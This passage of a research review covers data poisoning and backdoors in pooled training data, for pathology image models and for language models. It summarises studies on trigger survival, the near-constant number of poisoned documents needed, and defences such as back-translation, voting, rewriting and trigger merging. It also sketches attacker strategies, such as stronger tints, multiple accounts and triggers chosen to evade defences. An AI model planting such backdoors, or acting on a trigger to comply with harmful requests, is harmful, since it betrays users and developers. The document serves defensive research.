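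Later work has followed both routes. Xing and colleagues cite one new method that changes the training data and another that works without retraining, but each shares several authors with their paper, so neither is independent confirmation. They also note that the developers of two leading policies, π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics, mostly avoided the pooled dataset and collected their own data, keeping some conditions fixed and deliberately varying others. This fits Xing and colleagues' explanation, although the developers may have had other reasons for doing so.

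### What these augmentations would do to a trigger

Suppose one of the three Camelyon17 training hospitals were hostile and pasted a small yellow square onto some tumour patches labelled "normal". Stain jitter would slightly lighten or darken the square, but would not remove it or separate it from its label, so the backdoor should survive. Moving a robot's camera would probably have as little effect on a yellow sticker on the table, because the image generator would redraw the sticker along with everything else.

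A colour trigger is more vulnerable to jitter. If the attacker increases the haematoxylin in poisoned patches by 5% and the jitter multiplies all amounts by between 0.9 and 1.1, triggered patches range from 0.945 to 1.155 times the original amount. Most of that range overlaps with clean patches, so the trigger becomes unreliable. An increase of 30% gives a range of 1.17 to 1.43, which does not overlap with clean patches. An adaptive attacker could therefore use a stronger tint, provided that nobody noticed it among the hospitals' natural differences.

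The augmentation that works best for natural differences may therefore work poorly against an attacker, and the reverse also seems true. CutMix weakened small planted squares in earlier experiments but gave no benefit at the unseen hospital. A defender could combine CutMix with stain jitter, though CutMix might reduce the accuracy gained from the jitter.

None of these hospital or robot experiments planted a trigger. Filiot and colleagues tested attacks that slightly change a test image, and fine-tuning made all ten models more resistant to them, but these attacks don't change the training data. Datta and Shadbolt's restyled private datasets come closer, but their styles came from paintings, not from real differences between contributors.

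A combined test would also have to allow for ordinary errors, which are common at a new hospital. If a model with no backdoor had 65.2% accuracy and its errors were spread evenly between the two classes, it would label about 35% of tumour patches "normal". Stain jitter would reduce that to about 10% without defeating any trigger.

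## Rewriting text contributed to language models

Language models also learn from pooled data. A developer may train a model on web pages written by millions of strangers, then fine-tune it on questions and answers from hired writers. These contributors differ in style, subject and honesty. In text, a trigger is a word, a name or a way of writing, and the attacker's "label" can be a behaviour, such as insulting the user.

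There is little evidence that attackers on text interfere with one another, as some image attackers did. Adding honest text also seems to offer little protection against a fixed number of poisoned documents. Rewriting the text before training helps against some triggers, but at least one kind of poison survives the rewriting.

### Three triggers with one goal

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three names as triggers in the same language model. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on ten tasks of about 500 examples each. Each trigger appeared in 150 mislabeled examples (3% of the training data) spread across sentiment and toxicity tasks.

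The table compares success rates for models trained on one trigger with those for models trained on all three. No model was trained on "Tom Jerry", so its row shows how often the models give the attacker's label by ordinary error.

| Phrase | Llama 3.2, alone / together | Gemma 2, alone / together | Qwen 2.5, alone / together |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5% / 88.2% | 98.6% / 98.8% | 89.1% / 89.1% |
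| Martin King | 90.1% / 90.2% | 95.9% / 96.5% | 90.9% / 92.3% |
| Paris France | 91.7% / 91.5% | 94.4% / 94.9% | 91.2% / 90.7% |
| Tom Jerry | 19.9% / 21.0% | 20.1% / 21.7% | 18.8% / 18.4% |

The triggers did not weaken one another. The largest drop is 1.2 points, and Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that triggers can coexist without interference.

But their design left out both things that hurt attackers in the image experiments. Each trigger kept its 150 examples when the others joined, so there was no dilution. The setup also describes a single target class, so the triggers should not have conflicted. (The paper is unclear about which class, because its training example labels a positive review "negative" while its test measures the opposite error.) A hundred image attackers who all chose "deer" had also succeeded almost every time. To test for the backfiring effect, the researchers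 needed to give "James Bond" one target and "Martin King" another.

A second experiment suggests what might happen then. They trained Llama on "James Bond" together with two names that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar". The word "James" alone then triggered the backdoor 70.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% for a model trained only on "James Bond". With less similar names the figure was 43.0%, so the extra poison cannot explain the gain. The model had apparently learned to respond to a family of similar names. This helps attackers who share a target, but if "Jim Bar" had a different target, the same generalization should make the two backdoors interfere with each other.

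Sivapiromrat and colleagues also repaired a poisoned model. They reset the layers that had changed most, about two thirds of the parameters, and retrained them on a clean copy of the dataset. The attack's success rate fell from 90.3% to 26.8%, not far above the error rate for an unused phrase. But a defender who has a clean copy could train on it from the start.

### Why more honest text may not dilute the poison

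In the 2021 image experiments, each attacker's share of the data fell along with the number of photographs they poisoned, so the results can't show which mattered.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated them. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random.

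The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

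This alone does not prove that clean text fails to dilute poison, because larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments are more useful to someone pooling data for a model of a given size, who needs to know what happens when only the data grows. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

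This is likely because, as with the yellow square, nothing in the honest data contradicts the trigger. New contributors can outvote a contributor who labels pickups "automobile", but they never use the trigger phrase.

Suppose 1,000 contributors supply 1,000 documents each, and one of them includes 250 poisoned documents, or 0.025% of the total. Adding 99,000 honest contributors who supply as much each would cut that share to 0.00025%, but the model would still train on all 250. If some of the new contributors cooperate with the attacker, the number of poisoned documents rises. Limiting how much each contributor can supply may therefore help more than enlarging the pool, although an attacker can evade the limit by opening several accounts.

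The share still matters for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the relative rise in perplexity on clean text as

Δ(ε) ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Doubling the pool with honest text halves ε and divides the damage by 2ᵃ. Honest contributors can thus dilute somebody's careless or corrupted text while leaving a trigger in the same pool at full strength.

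The near-constant count comes from tests of three behaviours: producing gibberish, which is easy to learn and to measure; switching from English to German; and, in fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues warn that complex behaviours may need more poison, and they did not check whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and found that 250 poisoned documents had no effect after clean post-training at any model size, though each result came from a single run.

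Later training can also weaken poison that has no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poisoned public discussions that favour one of two rivals. Before instruction tuning, the poison had shifted the models' preferences by about the same amount at every size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

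### What rewording can remove

Rewording text is the closest equivalent to cropping or mixing photographs. Another model can paraphrase each item, or software can translate it into another language and back, which is called back-translation. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) states that these defences assume rewording will remove triggers but preserve meaning.

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, found that translating the whole training set into French and back before training helped defend BERT, a small language model, against poisoned data. They poisoned training examples by inserting a meaningless word and changing the labels. Without the defence, fewer than 300 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed almost completely.

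They also tried Levine and Feizi's voting method, splitting the data into either few parts (5, 2 and 5 for the three tasks below) or many (100, 20 and 100). Each cell shows attack success, then clean accuracy.

| Task | No defence | Back-translation | Voting, few parts | Voting, many parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% / 95.3% | 35.3% / 89.9% | 76.2% / 94.0% | 16.8% / 87.8% |
| Relation between two sentences | 100% / 84.3% | 11.3% / 83.1% | 53.6% / 82.3% | 10.5% / 79.0% |
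| Spam | 99.9% / 99.4% | 19.4% / 96.7% | 60.2% / 97.5% | 12.9% / 95.5% |

Back-translation nearly removed the backdoor from the sentence task. That task has three labels, and the defended model gets about 17% of ordinary examples wrong. If its errors are split evenly between the wrong labels, about 8% of examples would get the attacker's label without any backdoor, which is close to the 11.3% attack success rate in the table. The review task has two labels and an error rate of about 10%, so its attack success rate of 35.3% means much of the backdoor survived.

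The voting results fit well with the finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples. If 300 poisoned reviews are split evenly into five parts, each model trains on 60 of them. With 100 parts, each model trains on only three, which is probably too few to learn the trigger. Adding honest data can't reduce the number of poisoned examples per model, but splitting the data does. The defense lowered clean accuracy on reviews by 7.5 points.

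Rewriting can easily remove a meaningless trigger word, much as cropping can remove a small square from an image, but other triggers are harder to remove. *IMBERT* (2023) reports that attacks using a whole inserted sentence still succeeded about 99% of the time after round-trip translation, probably because translation tends to preserve fluent sentences. None of the defences in that paper stopped attacks that used a particular grammatical structure as the trigger.

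The evidence on grammatical triggers is mixed, however. In *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), translating test inputs into Chinese and back lowered the attack success rate on one model by 29 points for a grammatical trigger, 21 for an inserted sentence and 43 for a rare word. All three attacks still worked more than half the time. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) found that paraphrasing did better against grammatical triggers than filters that search for suspicious words. This is weak evidence for paraphrasing, because grammatical triggers don't add any suspicious words for those filters to detect.

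The benefit of rewording probably depends on how much the wording changes. A light paraphrase can keep the sentence structure, tone and order of ideas, along with any trigger that consists of these. CutMix has a similar weakness against patterns that cover the whole photograph.

Rewording would probably leave all three of the triggers that Sivapiromrat and colleagues used, because they are names, and a faithful paraphrase of a review about James Bond has to mention James Bond.

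### Rewriting towards safe examples

A rewriting model can also change what a text says. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tell the model to remove malicious intent from each training example. They also give it the three most similar texts from a collection of safe ones to imitate.

The tests used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, the models trained on 800 examples, half of them poisoned, and five attacks used triggers to get harmful requests past the models' refusals. In the second, 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful and there was no trigger. The table gives average attack success across the four models.

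| Defence | With triggers | Without triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Rewriting with the instruction and safe examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing helped little in the second test, presumably because a paraphrased harmful answer is still harmful. The improvement in that test came from the safe examples, although the models had complied with only about 13% of harmful requests before the poisoning.

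Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that safe examples make a benign rewrite more likely. In their formula, the examples multiply the odds of a benign rewrite by

p(examples | benign) / p(examples | malicious).

If the odds start even and this ratio is 2, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. But the proof assumes that the ratio is above 1, on the grounds that the examples come from a safe collection. This assumption is most of what the proof was meant to establish, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

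The method depends on the rewriter detecting harm, and the rewriter might miss a politely worded review with the wrong label or an answer that slightly favours one company. Like harmonisation, the method also pulls honest contributors' text towards a common reference, so it might smooth out a dialect or soften a nurse's description of an injury. Average scores on seven general benchmarks did not fall after rewriting, but those tests would hardly detect such losses.

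### Planting triggers and training them away

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) add their own triggers without changing the attacker's text. Agent augmentation did something similar with images but kept the correct labels. Kim and Lee instead create backdoors deliberately, using four short triggers that each lead to a string of random words. Each trigger goes into 1% of the training data.

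The idea is that the model will store the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers as one general feature. The defender then trains that feature away with 128 clean examples. For each one, let y be the correct answer, y_d the random words, and x_d the instruction with a planted trigger. The published loss is

L = CE(x, y) − 0.1 × log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)).

CE is the usual loss on the untriggered instruction x, π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and σ is the logistic function. The second term adds about 0.07 to the loss if the random words are far more likely than the correct answer, and shrinks towards zero as the correct answer becomes much more likely. The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger.

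The attacks in the next table made models answer rudely. The figures are success rates on 218 test instructions, without and with the defence.

| Trigger | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% / 0.9% | 48.6% / 0.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% / 0.5% | 82.1% / 0.0% |
| Grammatical structure | 96.3% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 0.0% |

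These results are much better than those from rewording, including on the spread-out triggers that rewording handles badly. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone removed only the writing-style backdoor on Llama 2 and left the other three above 80%. The drawback of the defence is that the defended Qwen3 models followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions, compared with 90% for a model that had never trained on poison.

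Whether the method would work against a small attack is less clear. The attackers here poisoned about 10,400 of 52,000 examples, but a few hundred can be enough to plant a backdoor. The defence also relies on the model treating unrelated triggers as the same. The less similar names in the experiments by Sivapiromrat and colleagues did not reinforce one another, which suggests that models sometimes treat triggers as separate. An attacker who knows the defence could look for a trigger that the model treats as separate from the planted ones.

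Kim and Lee used a single dataset whose answers all came from one model. Halloran and Bhatt likewise mixed poison into ready-made text. Neither test shows how the defence would handle contributors who write differently from one another, or several attackers with different goals.

### When the data looks clean

A defender may be unable to remove a poison from the text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a poison that survived eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They advise developers to also inspect the model's internal workings, and to audit its behaviour after training.

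An audit is more useful if the developer can trace a problem to a contributor. Ordinary training mixes every contributor's influence into the same weights, so the developer might have to retrain the model without each suspect in turn. With a design such as FlexOlmo, which keeps a removable part for each contributor, the developer could switch off one part at a time and repeat the audit. But if two contributors had planted the same backdoor, it might keep working with either part switched off, and the developer would have to switch off parts in pairs.
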